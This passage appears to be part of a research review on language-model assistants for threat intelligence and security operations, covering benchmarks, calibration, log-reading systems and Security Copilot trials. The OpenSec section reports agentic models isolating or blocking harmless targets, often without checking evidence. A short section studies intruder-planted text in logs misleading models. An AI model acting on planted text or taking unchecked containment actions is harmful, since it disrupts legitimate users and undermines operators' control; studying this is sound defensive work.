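None of these studies measured whether two security vendors would give the same attack the same labels. The nearest evidence compares vendors with MITRE. Saha, Lindorfer and Caballero (2025), in *From IOCs to Group Profiles*, searched 920 reports that ATT&CK cites and found technique identifiers in 122 of them. Those 122 listed 470 techniques for 63 groups, while ATT&CK, drawing on all the reports, linked only 451 techniques to its 152 groups. Some of the vendors' identifiers may have been out of date, but the comparison suggests that MITRE does not record every technique that vendors name.

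### From techniques to a named group

Once an assistant has a list of techniques, an analyst may ask which group uses them. MITRE staff advise against naming a culprit from techniques alone. Saha and colleagues measured how little techniques help identify a group by searching ATT&CK version 15.1, from 2024, for behaviours linked to only one group.

Only 52 of the 152 groups (34%) used a technique that no other group used, while 111 (73%) had at least one program of their own. But ATT&CK concentrates on well-documented groups. Adding Malpedia, a larger public catalogue of malware and attackers, raised the total to 807 groups. Of those, 64% had no behaviour of their own, even when the researchers included exploited vulnerabilities and extra techniques from the reports.

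Common techniques provide almost no evidence of who is responsible for an attack. ATT&CK linked 79 groups to Malicious File (T1204.002), in which a victim opens a harmful file, and 72 to emails with harmful attachments. Common techniques can also make unrelated groups look alike. For example, TA459 and APT12 each had five recorded techniques and shared three. All three were common, but the groups were still one of the 12 most similar pairs in the catalogue.

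A combination of techniques might identify a group even if no single technique does. Most pairs of groups shared few techniques. On average, only 7% of the techniques recorded for either group in a pair were recorded for both. Saha and colleagues warn that this low overlap may partly reflect gaps in the catalogue. Half of the groups had 14 or fewer recorded techniques, and 46% of all techniques were not linked to any group.

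Other groups may also use a technique that ATT&CK links to only one. In version 15.1, APT28 was the only group linked to Network Denial of Service (T1498), a common attack that floods a network with traffic. It was also the only group linked to Office Test, the registry setting from the AttackQA example. An assistant that found this setting on a computer and followed the link would have had only APT28 to name, and an analyst could easily mistake that for an identification of the attacker.

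The assistant also has to map the behaviour to the right techniques first. In the sandbox tests, 28% to 41% of the techniques the models named were wrong. If the assistant wrongly names a rare technique, it may point to a group whose methods don't appear in the evidence at all.

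## CyberThreat-Eval and invented details in threat reports

To write a threat report, an analyst has to decide which incidents deserve attention, find further sources, list the techniques used, pick out the indicators of compromise and explain what happened. *CyberThreat-Eval* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on all of these tasks. The researchers, most of whom work at Microsoft, built the benchmark from the daily work of a corporate threat intelligence team.

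### What the benchmark tests

The team's work has three stages:

1. In triage, an analyst reads an article about an attack, decides whether to pursue it and gives it a priority. The benchmark has 488 articles for this.
2. In deep search, the analyst looks for other pages that add something about the same incident, starting from one of 55 articles.
3. In drafting, the analyst writes the report. The benchmark has 1,310 indicators, 1,565 technique labels and 412 articles for passages on who was responsible and how the attack happened.

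Security experts supplied the reference answers. GPT-4o scored the written passages from 1 to 5, using criteria that senior experts had helped write. The experts reviewed its scores on about 100 articles, and after two rounds of changes they agreed with them more than 95% of the time.

The models were GPT-4o, OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini, and versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini that the researchers had fine-tuned on the company's security data. All four are much older than the models Vasan and colleagues tested.

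| Measure | GPT-4o | o3-mini | GPT-4o, tuned | GPT-4o mini, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage precision | 36% | 40% | 34% | 35% |
| Triage recall | 99% | 91% | 98% | 98% |
| Useful extra pages per incident | 3.5 | 3.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Indicator precision | 82% | 85% | 88% | 69% |
| Technique precision | 28% | 35% | 24% | 18% |
| Technique recall | 23% | 18% | 18% | 14% |
| Accuracy on who was responsible (out of 5) | 1.5 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 2.4 |
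| Accuracy on how it happened (out of 5) | 3.5 | 4.6 | 4.4 | 3.8 |

The triage figures are for short summaries of the articles and are consistent with 99 of the 488 articles being worth pursuing. GPT-4o accepted 273 articles and missed one of the 99, so it cut the analysts' reading by a little under half but left them 175 articles to reject by hand.

Chen and colleagues do not report recall for indicators, so a model could have scored well by listing only the obvious ones. The scores for passages on who was responsible should also be read with caution, because the averages for o3-mini and the tuned GPT-4o match to within 0.001 on all six criteria. This is very unlikely for two different models and may be a copying error.

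### A commit identifier and a misnamed technique

Chen and colleagues give two examples of wrong technical details. They did not record what analysts did with these details, but the likely next steps are fairly clear.

In one example, the model took a string beginning 96ad4e from an article and presented it as the SHA-1 hash of a malicious file. The string was a commit identifier, the label that the version-control program Git gives to a saved change in a software project. Git usually makes these labels with SHA-1 too, so both kinds of string have 40 characters drawn from the same 16 symbols.

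An analyst would probably search the organisation's computers for a file with that hash. The search might take minutes and would find nothing, because the hash identifies a code change rather than a file. The mistake would do more harm if the analyst took the empty result as evidence that the malware is absent and closed the case. If the team shares its list of indicators, other organisations will repeat the search.

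In the other example, the model called T1556.004 "Bypass User Account Control". That ID belongs to Network Device Authentication, in which an attacker alters the software of a device such as a router so that a password the attacker chose always works. Bypass User Account Control is T1548.002, a Windows technique for gaining administrator rights without the usual prompt.

The ATT&CK identifier was right but the name was wrong, so a test that compared only identifiers would mark the answer correct. An analyst who opened the ATT&CK entry would see the mismatch at once, but one who went by the name would examine Windows computers, perhaps for hours, while the attacker could still log in to the router.

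### Why these errors are hard to notice

Chen and colleagues call both errors hallucinations, but each string is a real identifier to which the model gave the wrong meaning, so checking its format would not reveal the error. *Proactively Detecting Threats* (2026), a test of Gemini models on indicators, left out hashes on the grounds that their regular structure produces almost no false positives, but the commit identifier is one such false positive.

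Fluent explanations can hide errors too. Chen and colleagues also built the Threat Research Agent, an assistant that their analysts use. In a report on attacks against Ivanti's remote-access products, the agent listed Indicator Removal (T1070) with high confidence because the attackers had changed firewall rules and made a drive writable. Neither action removes traces of an attack, and ATT&CK has a separate technique for changing a firewall. The explanation still sounds plausible, and a reader has to know the definition of T1070 to object to it.

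### Accuracy on full-length reports

Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence*, argued that earlier tests had been too easy. Several studies had reported precision of 83% to 89% on passages of about 18 to 106 words. Mezzi and colleagues used 350 complete reports, averaging 3,009 words, on attacks by 86 groups. They asked GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large 2 to extract four details from each. These are the F1 scores without examples or fine-tuning:

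| Detail | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Mistral Large 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group responsible | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Campaign (group and start date) | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Vulnerabilities exploited | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Attack vector (how the attackers got in) | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.74 |

About three in ten of the vulnerabilities the models listed were wrong, and the models missed at least one in ten of the correct ones. Fine-tuning raised Gemini's score on attack vectors to 0.87 but lowered GPT-4o's score on groups to 0.68.

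The models did much worse without a report to read. Given only a group's name and description, they recalled between 6% and 17% of the vulnerabilities the group had exploited.

To test consistency, the researchers also asked the models each question ten times, with settings meant to make the answers repeatable, and calculated a range for each score. The widest range was 0.02 when the models read a report and 0.06 when they answered from memory.

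Mezzi and colleagues treat this as a serious problem, although the ranges are narrow. These are ranges of average scores, however, and two runs can score the same while naming different vulnerabilities. The ranges therefore don't show how often an analyst who asked twice about the same report would get different answers.

**Calibration.** A model is well calibrated if it is right about 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%. The usual measure of the gap is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into bands by confidence and calculate

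ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in band b, N is the total number of answers, and the other two terms are the share of right answers and the average confidence in that band. A perfect score is 0.

Mezzi and colleagues could measure calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, only for GPT-4o, the one model whose token probabilities they could access. Its calibration error was 0.28 for vulnerabilities and 0.16 for groups. Since 67% of the vulnerabilities it listed were correct, an error of 0.28 would fit an average confidence of about 95%.

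### Newer models on the same reports

Qian (2026), in *From Unreliable to Usable*, tested two cheap recent models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, and a more expensive one, GPT-6.1-Sol, on the same collection of reports. The three models found 86% to 90% of the vulnerabilities in the answer key, about the same as the models of 2024.

The models' precision on vulnerabilities was only 6% to 7%, but this doesn't mean that models have become worse. Qian scored everything a model listed against an answer key that contained only each attack's main details. GLM-5.3-Flash listed about 15 vulnerabilities per report, while the key had at most two.

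To find out what the extra items were, Qian had two other language models label a sample of 360, with a third to settle disagreements. The estimated shares were:

- 65.6% were real details that the report mentioned only as background.
- 19.9% were relevant to the attack but missing from the answer key.
- 1.2% had no support in the report. This is a lower bound, because the check was lenient.

Qian presents these figures as shares of the errors, but the full breakdown also includes 10% that were right, so they seem to be shares of everything the models listed. Either way, the models rarely fabricated details when they had a report to work from. Most errors were like the commit identifier, a real string in the wrong role.

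Calibration had not improved. The models usually stated a confidence above 80 out of 100, and their calibration error ranged from 0.53 to 0.94. GPT-6.1-Sol was no better than the cheap models. The strict answer key explains part of the gap between confidence and accuracy, but even if the relevant extra items count as right, only about 30% of the answers were right.

### Checking details against outside databases

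The Threat Research Agent checks its answers against sources such as VirusTotal, which collects antivirus verdicts on files and addresses. The table compares each model alone with the same model inside the agent.

| Model | Indicator precision | Technique precision | Technique recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.4% → 85.0% | 27.9% → 30.7% | 22.7% → 21.6% |
| o3-mini | 85.0% → 88.6% | 34.8% → 41.9% | 17.6% → 15.6% |
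| GPT-4o, tuned | 88.5% → 90.3% | 23.9% → 25.1% | 18.5% → 18.4% |
| GPT-4o mini, tuned | 69.4% → 74.7% | 17.7% → 21.1% | 14.1% → 13.6% |

Chen and colleagues write that the agent improved indicator precision by 26 percentage points, but their own figures show a gain of two to five points. With GPT-4o, the agent removed about one wrong indicator in seven and quadrupled the time the task took. The agent also gathers extra sources and uses expert feedback, so the database checks may not account for all of the gain.

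A missing VirusTotal entry is also hard to interpret. The agent's Ivanti report listed four file hashes, and three were not in VirusTotal. The article dated from the day Ivanti disclosed the attacks, so the files may have been too new. A commit identifier would also be missing from VirusTotal.

Technique identifiers are easier to check because ATT&CK lists every valid one. *CortexCTI* (2026), a system that turns threat reports into a searchable database, checks every identifier its model produces against that list. A real identifier paired with the wrong name, as with T1556.004, would still pass unless the program also compared names.

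CortexCTI's own instructions to the model, published in August 2026, still give T1562.001 for disabling security tools, although MITRE had revoked it in April.

Another approach is to keep the model from writing indicators at all. In Gomez and Caballero (2026), *TagZilla*, an ordinary program finds every string in a report that has the form of an indicator, and a small open model, gpt-oss-20b, classifies each one. The model therefore can't alter a hash or make one up. On 1,534 strings from 100 reports, TagZilla separated malicious indicators from harmless ones and false matches with an F1 of 0.99, a strong result, though 85% of the strings were malicious.

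The system also checks what kind of object each hash describes, which the model in CyberThreat-Eval got wrong. Gomez and Caballero don't report a test on commit identifiers.

The model still made errors of meaning. For example, it labeled download.cnet.com malicious because attackers had once placed infected programs on that site. A company that blocked the address would cut off a legitimate service. A check against a list of well-known domains caught the mistake.

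Malicious code is harder to read than a report, because the program may assemble an address only when it runs. In *SCRIPTIOC-BENCH* (2026), a test on malicious scripts, the best model reached an F1 of only 0.65. Ordinary text-processing tools and task-specific training together improved a small model's precision.

### Quoting the source passage

An assistant can attach a passage from the source to each claim. In CTI2TTP, an ordinary program finds these passages. Cheng and colleagues checked 777 attacker actions from 40 reports and found that 99.87% of the passages supported the action. They also found no fabrications among the 199 technical details that the system had copied, such as commands and file paths.

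Yet about 18% of the techniques the system named were wrong. Good quotations prevented fabrication but did not ensure that the model interpreted the passage correctly. The article with the commit identifier did contain that string, so a quotation would have seemed to support the error unless the analyst read the surrounding text. CTI2TTP also works only with parent techniques, so it could not detect a wrong name for the sub-technique T1556.004.

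Models do worse when they have to supply the evidence themselves. Under Qian's strictest measure, the evidence matched the answer for 24% of GLM-5.3-Flash's extractions and 40% of GPT-6.1-Sol's. Many failures were differences in wording. A model might answer "Spearphishing Link" where the report described a malicious hyperlink in an email, and an analyst would probably accept that answer.

### Asking several times

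Qian also ran each extraction five times and ranked the answers by how often they came up. Precision was 12 to 23 percentage points higher for the most frequent 30% than for the full set. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, precision on groups rose from 32% to 50%.

This ranking can help an analyst decide what to check first. For vulnerabilities, reviewing the top 20% of the list would have found 96% of the right answers. But the ranking failed for groups, where 11 of the first 13 answers were wrong. A model can misread a passage the same way every time.

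To test this, Qian added one false sentence to each of 45 reports. When the sentence tied a made-up vulnerability to the attack, the two cheap models accepted it in 96% and 100% of cases. On average, the false answers recurred in 89% of repeated runs, with about the same stated confidence as the true ones.

This test is partly unfair because a model given only the report can't know that one of its sentences is false. The results were more telling when a sentence described a made-up vulnerability as unrelated to the case. DeepSeek-V4-Flash still linked the vulnerability to the attack 27% of the time, and GLM-5.3-Flash did so 4.5% of the time.

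### Abstaining when unsure

An assistant can also withhold answers below a chosen level of confidence. Raising CTI2TTP's cut-off above 0.75 gave GPT-4o precision over 90%, while recall stayed above 75%. A cut-off of 0.525 or lower kept more than 98% of the correct techniques, but precision was only about 63% to 72%. A SOC could use the strict setting for automatic responses and the loose one for leads that an analyst will check.

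The cut-off has to suit the material as well as the model. Qian found that cut-offs chosen on older reports did not carry over to reports from 2022 to 2025.

Research outside security suggests that a single threshold may also be too crude. Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, used one threshold for whether a question could be answered and another for whether the model's answer was right. With a small model, this kept 75% of the correct answers, while a single threshold kept 31% under the same error limits. One of those limits allowed a wrong-answer rate of 50%, which is far too high for most security work, and Wagner found that a model's accuracy restricts how far that rate can fall.

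Training a model to abstain may help less than it seems to. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) attributes most of the apparent benefit to better answers, with little improvement in choosing when to decline. Krishna's tuned Llama fits this pattern. It answered more accurately but abstained less often when the search had failed.

*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) describes how to choose a cut-off that keeps the error rate among accepted answers below a set limit with high probability. The method needs a calibration set of questions with known answers. A SOC would need experts to label a sample of its own reports and alerts, and to label new ones when the material changes.

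## Assistants that also read an organisation's logs

ATT&CK does not record which of an organisation's machines an intruder has reached, what those machines normally do, or whether an analyst can safely disconnect one of them. Practitioners complain about this gap.

An attack can go unnoticed if the detection system has no record of what is normal. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, simulated a company with 200 staff and about 415,000 log events a day. The system detected no bulk copying of data until it learned how much each account usually read from each database table at each hour, after which it caught 29 of 39 cases.

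### The Security Event Response Copilot

Ismail, Kurnia and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security Operations Center*, built the Security Event Response Copilot (SERC) for Wazuh, a free system that monitors an organisation's logs and records suspicious events. In one of their tests, a simulated attack encrypted files on a computer, as ransomware does. SERC handles an event like this in five steps:

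1. Wazuh writes a structured record of the event. Some records include an ATT&CK identifier, which here would be T1486, Data Encrypted for Impact.
2. A language model rewrites the record as plain text, with the severity, the ATT&CK tactic and a description of what happened.
3. SERC searches three collections: incident-response guides, ATT&CK, and the Cybersecurity Framework, a guide to managing cyber risk from the US standards agency NIST.
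4. A model receives the event and the retrieved passages, and writes instructions for the analyst.
5. The instructions appear in a tab beside the event in Wazuh, where the analyst can ask follow-up questions.

For the ransomware event, the response guides are the most likely source of urgent advice, such as disconnecting the computer. ATT&CK explains the technique and recommends backups, which help only if the organisation already has them. The event includes the computer's name, but none of the three collections describes the organisation, so SERC can't determine whether that computer is a spare laptop or the main file server.

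SERC regularly updates its copy of ATT&CK from MITRE's servers, but if Wazuh's rules are out of date, an event labelled T1562.001 would still point to a revoked entry.

Ismail and colleagues ran 12 attack scenarios and compared SERC's advice with a public set of response plans. The scoring was automated, and no analyst rated or used the advice. GPT-4o's answers had a cosine similarity to the plans of between 47% and 76%. On BERTScore, which compares words by their meaning in context, GPT-4o and Mistral's Pixtral had F1 scores between 84.9% and 87.2% in every scenario.

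That range is too narrow to separate good advice from bad. Text similarity also misses some of the most serious errors, because advice to isolate the wrong server reads almost exactly like advice to isolate the right one. The researchers did not test the models without retrieval, so the scores don't show whether the three collections helped.

### Filtering the logs before retrieval

SERC starts from a single event, but evidence of an attack is usually spread across several logs. Cadet, Koh and colleagues (2026) built a system that searches the logs themselves, described in *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis*. It runs a library of prepared queries, summarises the results, and gives a language model the seven summaries most relevant to each question.

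The researchers used ATT&CK to label each query in the system's library with the technique it looks for, but the system doesn't retrieve anything from the catalogue. The labels make gaps in the library easy to see. It covers 16 of about 200 enterprise techniques. It doesn't cover OS Credential Dumping, because detecting that takes detailed records from individual computers and the system reads mainly network traffic and Windows event logs. The system would probably miss a theft of credentials from LSASS until the attacker used them elsewhere.

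One test case was a malware infection that left 3,694 log events. Three queries reduced them to these findings:

- Network alerts linked one internal address to malicious traffic.
- Login records showed which person and which computer used that address.
- Web records showed the same address downloading a script from an outside server.

No single log identified the victim. The model matched the address across the three summaries and named the person, the computer and the attacker's server.

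Cadet and colleagues tested the system on 17 malware infections from published training exercises, using 129 questions and experts' solutions. The table gives recall for all the questions, but precision only for those whose answer is a list.

| Model | Recall | Precision on lists | Time per incident | Cost per incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 94% | 76% | 100 s | $0.12 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 89% | 75% | 110 s | $0.008 |
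| Llama 3.1 70B, run locally | 81% | 65% | 200 s | Hardware only |
| Cisco Foundation-Sec-8B, run locally | 71% | 30% | 376 s | Hardware only |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 31% | 19 s | $0.09 |
| GPT-5.2 | 68% | 29% | 17 s | $0.09 |

True precision may be higher, because the solutions list only confirmed indicators. But some wrong answers could do harm. In one case GPT-5.2 listed two Microsoft addresses as possible attacker servers, and a SOC that blocked them might have cut its own staff off from Microsoft's services.

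The researchers also tried giving the models raw logs without the queries. Claude Sonnet 4 could fit only 158 of the 3,694 events from the case above in its input, and its recall fell from 100% to 50%. Newer models accept much longer inputs and might handle a case this small, but a real incident can produce millions of entries.

A second test used a staged attack on a Windows network, with 26 steps in about 15 minutes. Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3 each found 25 of them, and no model reported a step that had not happened. The models worked through the attack in five-minute windows, and when Claude received all 15 minutes at once, its recall fell from 96% to 62%.

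Cadet and colleagues then compared Claude's advice with what the human defenders had done. Claude recommended eight of the nine measures they counted, along with three others. The scoring was generous because it treated isolating the domain controller, the server that handles logins for the whole network, as the same measure as restarting it. A restart interrupts logins for minutes, while isolation lasts until someone reverses it. Nobody's work depends on that server in an exercise, so the comparison can't show which measure a company could tolerate.

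The researchers report three kinds of failure:

- **The queries missed evidence.** One query returned only the ten most common results and dropped an eleventh attacker address. In another case, the usual filter would have removed traffic to a Google storage service as harmless, but the attacker had put the malware there.
- **The evidence didn't reach the model.** On the largest case, raising the limit on prompt length increased recall from 27% to 98%.
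- **The model misread the evidence.** Asked for the victim's user account, GPT-4 gave the account that belonged to the computer itself.

Cadet and colleagues developed the queries on known examples of the attacks they tested, then corrected many of these failures using the test cases. A SOC's recall is therefore likely to be lower on unfamiliar attacks. In Canale's simulation, a system that combined detection rules, statistics and a language model found 61% of attacks in the main test, but only 17% of attacks of types not used for tuning.

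### CyberAlly

*CyberAlly* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant for training exercises in which a red team attacks a simulated network and a blue team defends it. The network imitates a shipping port, with office computers, tide sensors, conveyor belts and autonomous trains. Wazuh sends its alerts to the defenders' chat channel, where CyberAlly removes duplicates and a simple classifier discards those that look harmless.

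For the remaining alerts, GPT-4o receives material from two knowledge graphs, which link computers, alerts and past responses. One graph covers earlier exercises and the other the current one. CyberAlly can also draw on ATT&CK. It posts a summary, recommended commands and its reasoning, and a defender decides whether to open a ticket.

Much of the filtering can be done without a language model. In a two-day exercise, setting aside background noise reduced more than 60,000 alerts to 2,511, and removing duplicates reduced those to 210.

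Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers*, report what happened when teams used a version of CyberAlly in the exercises:

| Measure | Before | With CyberAlly |
|---|---|---|
| False positives | 70% | 35% |
| Time to investigate | 3 hours | 1 hour |
| Average response time | 8 hours | 90 minutes |
| Tickets created automatically | 10% | 75% |
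| Time to resolve a ticket | Not given | Under 40 minutes for most |

Mohsin and colleagues do not describe a control group or say how they obtained the "before" figures. The defenders may also have improved with practice or faced easier attacks. The 40-minute figure has no comparison, so it can't show that CyberAlly saved time. Trials that randomly assign people to work with or without an assistant give much better evidence on speed.

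If the false-positive figure is the share of false alerts among those that reached the analysts, then 70 of every 100 alerts before CyberAlly were false and 30 were real. The filter would have to remove about 54 of the 70 false alerts to bring the share down to 35% without losing a real one. But the percentage alone would not show whether it had removed real alerts as well.

In Canale's simulation, language models removed 90% of the false alarms they reviewed but also dismissed 31% to 44% of the attacks. Mohsin and colleagues describe CyberAlly's mistakes as rare but give no count.

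CyberAlly could also isolate computers and block addresses under the analysts' supervision. The analysts had to reverse some unintended blocks, but Mohsin and colleagues do not report how many there were, how long they lasted or what they interrupted.

### Adding knowledge of the network

*DEFENGRAPH* (Wang, Moore and colleagues, 2026), a later study by some of the same researchers, has a proper comparison, though it measures advice rather than speed. The researchers gave 24 cases from the port exercises to GPT-4o and compared its suggestions with the actions in the defenders' tickets. The tickets contained 69 actions, judging by the reported percentages.

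| What GPT-4o received | Suggestions | Ticket actions matched | Harmful suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The alert only | 172 | 10 | 5 |
| The alert and text found by ordinary retrieval | 171 | 14 | 6 |
| A graph of past exercises, with a simple search | 134 | 15 | 8 |
| The same graph, with a better search and a filter | 147 | 36 | 8 |
| The same, plus a graph of current events | 171 | 50 | 6 |

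Ordinary retrieval added little, partly because it found the wrong tickets. For an alert about a login on a Linux server, it returned an old ticket about an anonymous login on a Windows network. Both were about suspicious logins, but the steps for one would not work for the other.

GPT-4o matched 72% of ticket actions when it had local history, but 37% when the researchers cleared the graph of current events before each exercise. All the cases came from exercises on one simulated port, so a real organisation might gain less from that history.

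Most of the unmatched suggestions were not necessarily wrong, since tickets usually record only the final outcome. But Wang and colleagues classified six of the full system's 171 suggestions as harmful. In one example, a model recommended disconnecting a computer from the network because a single Windows setting had changed. In another, it recommended blocking remote desktop access after a harmless connection error.

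They also present a case where broader action was right. When the system had only past exercises to use, it recommended blocking one suspicious address. Once it had a recent ticket about two neighbouring addresses, it recommended blocking the whole range of 256, as the defenders had done. That range includes the computer that the first harmful suggestion would have cut off. Whether a block is safe depends on what else uses those addresses, and an assistant can use that information only if the organisation keeps it up to date.

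Models that can act on their own advice often act against harmless targets as well as real threats. In *OpenSec*, Barnes (2026) let four models investigate 40 simulated incidents each, with the power to isolate computers, block domains and reset accounts. Whenever a model acted, it identified the real threat, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 also acted against at least one harmless target in 45% of incidents, and GPT-5.2 did so in 82.5%.

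Claude Sonnet 4.5 took its first action at step 10.6 of 15 on average, compared with step 4.1 for GPT-5.2. It took no action in 37.5% of incidents, and the scoring did not penalise a model for letting a real attack continue. For all four models, only 38% to 54% of actions followed a check of trusted evidence about the target.

### Text that an intruder may have written

An assistant that reads logs and emails also reads text from outside the organisation. An intruder may have written some of it, and that part can mislead the assistant about what happened or what to do.

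Barnes counted a model as misled in an incident if its action used a detail that appeared only in planted text. The most effective kind of planted text misled the models in 15% to 25% of incidents, and the other two kinds in 0% to 10%. With 40 incidents per model, the differences between models could be due to chance. All four models are about a year old.

In Canale's simulation, misleading text increased the share of attacks that the models wrongly dismissed. Canale's full system limits the damage with a fixed rule that sends the most serious alerts straight to analysts without using the model. About 80% of the attacks it detected reached analysts this way. Canale then tried to mislead the model about seven of the remaining attacks. The model dismissed none, but seven is too few to show that the protection is reliable.

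## Trials of Microsoft Security Copilot

The time savings reported for CyberAlly were measured without a control group. Better evidence on speed comes from controlled studies of Security Copilot, an assistant that Microsoft sells to security teams. It works inside Microsoft's security products, where it summarises incidents, explains malicious scripts, drafts reports and recommends responses.

These studies test a commercial product with several features, so they can't show what ATT&CK adds to an assistant. Another limitation is that Microsoft staff ran them. They are still useful here because they measure how long analysts take, which Krishna, Alhuzali and the developers of SERC did not.

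### Professionals and novices in a simulated SOC

In *Randomized Controlled Trial for Copilot for Security*, Edelman, Bono and colleagues (2024) tested people on two simulated attacks in Microsoft Defender XDR, which security teams use to investigate incidents. In one, an intruder moved between computers and spread ransomware. In the other, a fraudster took over a mailbox and sent false business emails from it.

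The researchers randomly assigned half the participants to use Copilot and the other half to use the same product without it. This should make the two groups about equally skilled, so a large difference in their results probably comes from Copilot. Participants wrote a summary of an incident, then answered multiple-choice questions about the attacker's scripts, the facts of the incident and the right response.

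The first round, in October 2023, had 149 novices with basic IT skills. The second, that winter, had 147 security professionals, 110 of whom had at least five years' experience. The results are for a version of Copilot that is about three years old.

In the table, an asterisk marks a time difference that is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

| Task | Professionals' score, without → with Copilot | Professionals' time saved | Novices' score, without → with Copilot | Novices' time saved |
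|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripts (out of 5) | 3.54 → 3.97 | 10.1%* | 2.87 → 3.84 | 22.0% |
| Facts of the incident (out of 5) | 3.15 → 3.13 | 20.5% | 2.88 → 3.59 | 16.7% |
| Response (out of 5) | 2.95 → 2.97 | −26.3% | 2.70 → 3.87 | 19.2%* |
| Summary (key facts out of 15) | 4.67 → 6.95 | 46.2% | 5.89 → 10.61 | 28.5%* |
| Overall (questions only, out of 15) | 9.07 → 9.74 | 23.1% | 7.15 → 9.67 | 25.9% |

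Professionals with Copilot were about 23% faster and 7% more accurate overall, but on the response questions they were 26.3% slower, with no significant gain in accuracy. Novices' accuracy improved much more, by 35% overall and 43% on the response questions.

The 7% figure is less certain than it looks, because the three section scores should add up to the overall score but show a gain of about 4%, from 9.64 without Copilot to 10.07 with it. Edelman and colleagues do not explain the difference. For the novices, the section scores add up to a gain of 34%, close to the published figure.

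Among participants with Copilot, novices scored higher than professionals on the response questions, 3.87 to 2.97. The professionals may have relied more on their own judgement, or the questions may have changed between rounds. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that they built the tasks closely around Copilot's features, which will not fit real work as well.

The participants knew whether they had Copilot. In their May 2026 survey, Ndichu and colleagues also note that nobody had independently replicated the trial.

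### How the researchers adjusted speed for accuracy

A person can finish quickly by guessing. Many novices without Copilot seem to have given up and guessed or left questions blank, so their raw times would make them look efficient. The researchers therefore estimated how long the control group would have needed to match the Copilot group's accuracy:

1. They used the control group's results to estimate how the time people took varied with their accuracy.
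2. From that relationship, they predicted how long the control group would take to reach the Copilot group's accuracy.
3. They compared the prediction with the Copilot group's actual time. To see how much the answer could vary by chance, they repeated the calculation on random resamples of the data, a method called bootstrapping.

Suppose the control group averages 9 points in 40 minutes, and each extra point is associated with two more minutes. The Copilot group averages 10 points in 34 minutes. The control group's predicted time for 10 points is 42 minutes, so the saving is 8/42, or 19%. Without adjusting for score, the saving would be 6/40, or 15%.

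This adjustment compares different people, so it doesn't show how much better the same person would do with more time. Someone who scores well and works slowly may be careful, or may be slow for an unrelated reason. The prediction also becomes less reliable the further it gets from the control group's scores. For novices, it had to reach 2.5 points above the control group's average.

Edelman and colleagues also give two sets of figures for the professionals without explaining why they differ. The overall saving is 22% in one place and 23.1% in another. The saving on scripts is 14% and significant in the first, but 10.1% and not significant in the second.

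### Why professionals were slower on the response task

Edelman and colleagues suggest that loading time may explain the slowdown. Copilot often took more than 20 seconds to open. The control group spent 61% less time on the response task than on the next shortest task, so a fixed delay would have had more effect on it.

A single 20-second delay could explain the whole 26.3% slowdown only if the control group needed 76 seconds or less, and the researchers do not publish that group's time in seconds or minutes. The professionals may also have spent time reading advice that didn't change their answers, in which case faster loading would recover only part of the lost time.

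Of the four tasks, this one is closest to the decision an analyst faces while an intruder is still active.

### Summaries without a check for errors

Professionals saved the most time on the summary, where they could paste in Copilot's text. Security experts listed 15 key facts about the incident, and a language model counted how many each summary included. The researchers did not ask it to look for unsupported claims, so a fabricated claim would not lower a summary's content score.

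Other research suggests that such errors are common. *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response* reports that model-written summaries omitted critical details in 35% of cases and contained inaccuracies in 42%, though these rates may not apply to Copilot. That study involved 18 analysts and 50 incidents, according to *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), a field study of a university SOC. Analysts who worked on the summaries with a model still spent less effort than they would have alone.

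According to *From Hype to ROI* (2026), an economic model of assistants in SOCs, published gains mostly measure elapsed time rather than analysts' effort and do not isolate the cost of correcting errors.

### How much time users thought they had saved

Novices who used Copilot said that it had saved them 38 minutes on average, but the control group finished only about 5 minutes later. Edelman and colleagues conclude that users overestimated the saving roughly sevenfold.

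The researchers offer a more generous reading, in which users were estimating how long they would have needed to do equally well without Copilot. The 38 minutes would match the adjusted saving of 25.9% only if the work would have taken almost two and a half hours without Copilot. The researchers do not give the total times needed to check this.

Users sometimes judge the benefit correctly. Bono and Xu (2024), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators*, tested 181 freelancers on sign-in problems and device settings. Copilot users were 34.53% more accurate and took 29.79% less time after the same kind of adjustment. Bono and Xu report that these users correctly perceived both improvements.

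That trial also had a more realistic control group. Participants could use any other tools, and 25% of those without Copilot used another AI tool, mostly ChatGPT. The result therefore measures what Copilot adds to the tools people already have. Edelman and colleagues gave the professionals none of their usual tools, which could have made Copilot look more useful than it would be in their own SOC.

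Marketing can present opinions as measured results. Microsoft's 2025 e-book *From Alert Fatigue to Proactive Defense* claims that Copilot improves the quality and clarity of reports by 86%. The cited page of the trial contains no such measurement, but it does give a score of 86.3 out of 100 for how strongly professionals agreed that Copilot had improved their work. Their writing quality, as scored by a language model, rose by 10%. The e-book also quotes the 43% gain on the response task without mentioning that it applies only to novices.

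### Incidents in real organisations

*Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (Bono, Grana and Xu, 2024) used records from live operations to compare 89 organisations that had adopted Security Copilot with 88 similar ones that had not, across 95,522 incidents. It measured mean time to resolution from when an analyst opened the incident.

The organisations chose for themselves whether to adopt Copilot, so the researchers could not simply compare the two groups afterwards. They used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares how much each group changed:

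effect = (A₁ − A₀) − (C₁ − C₀)

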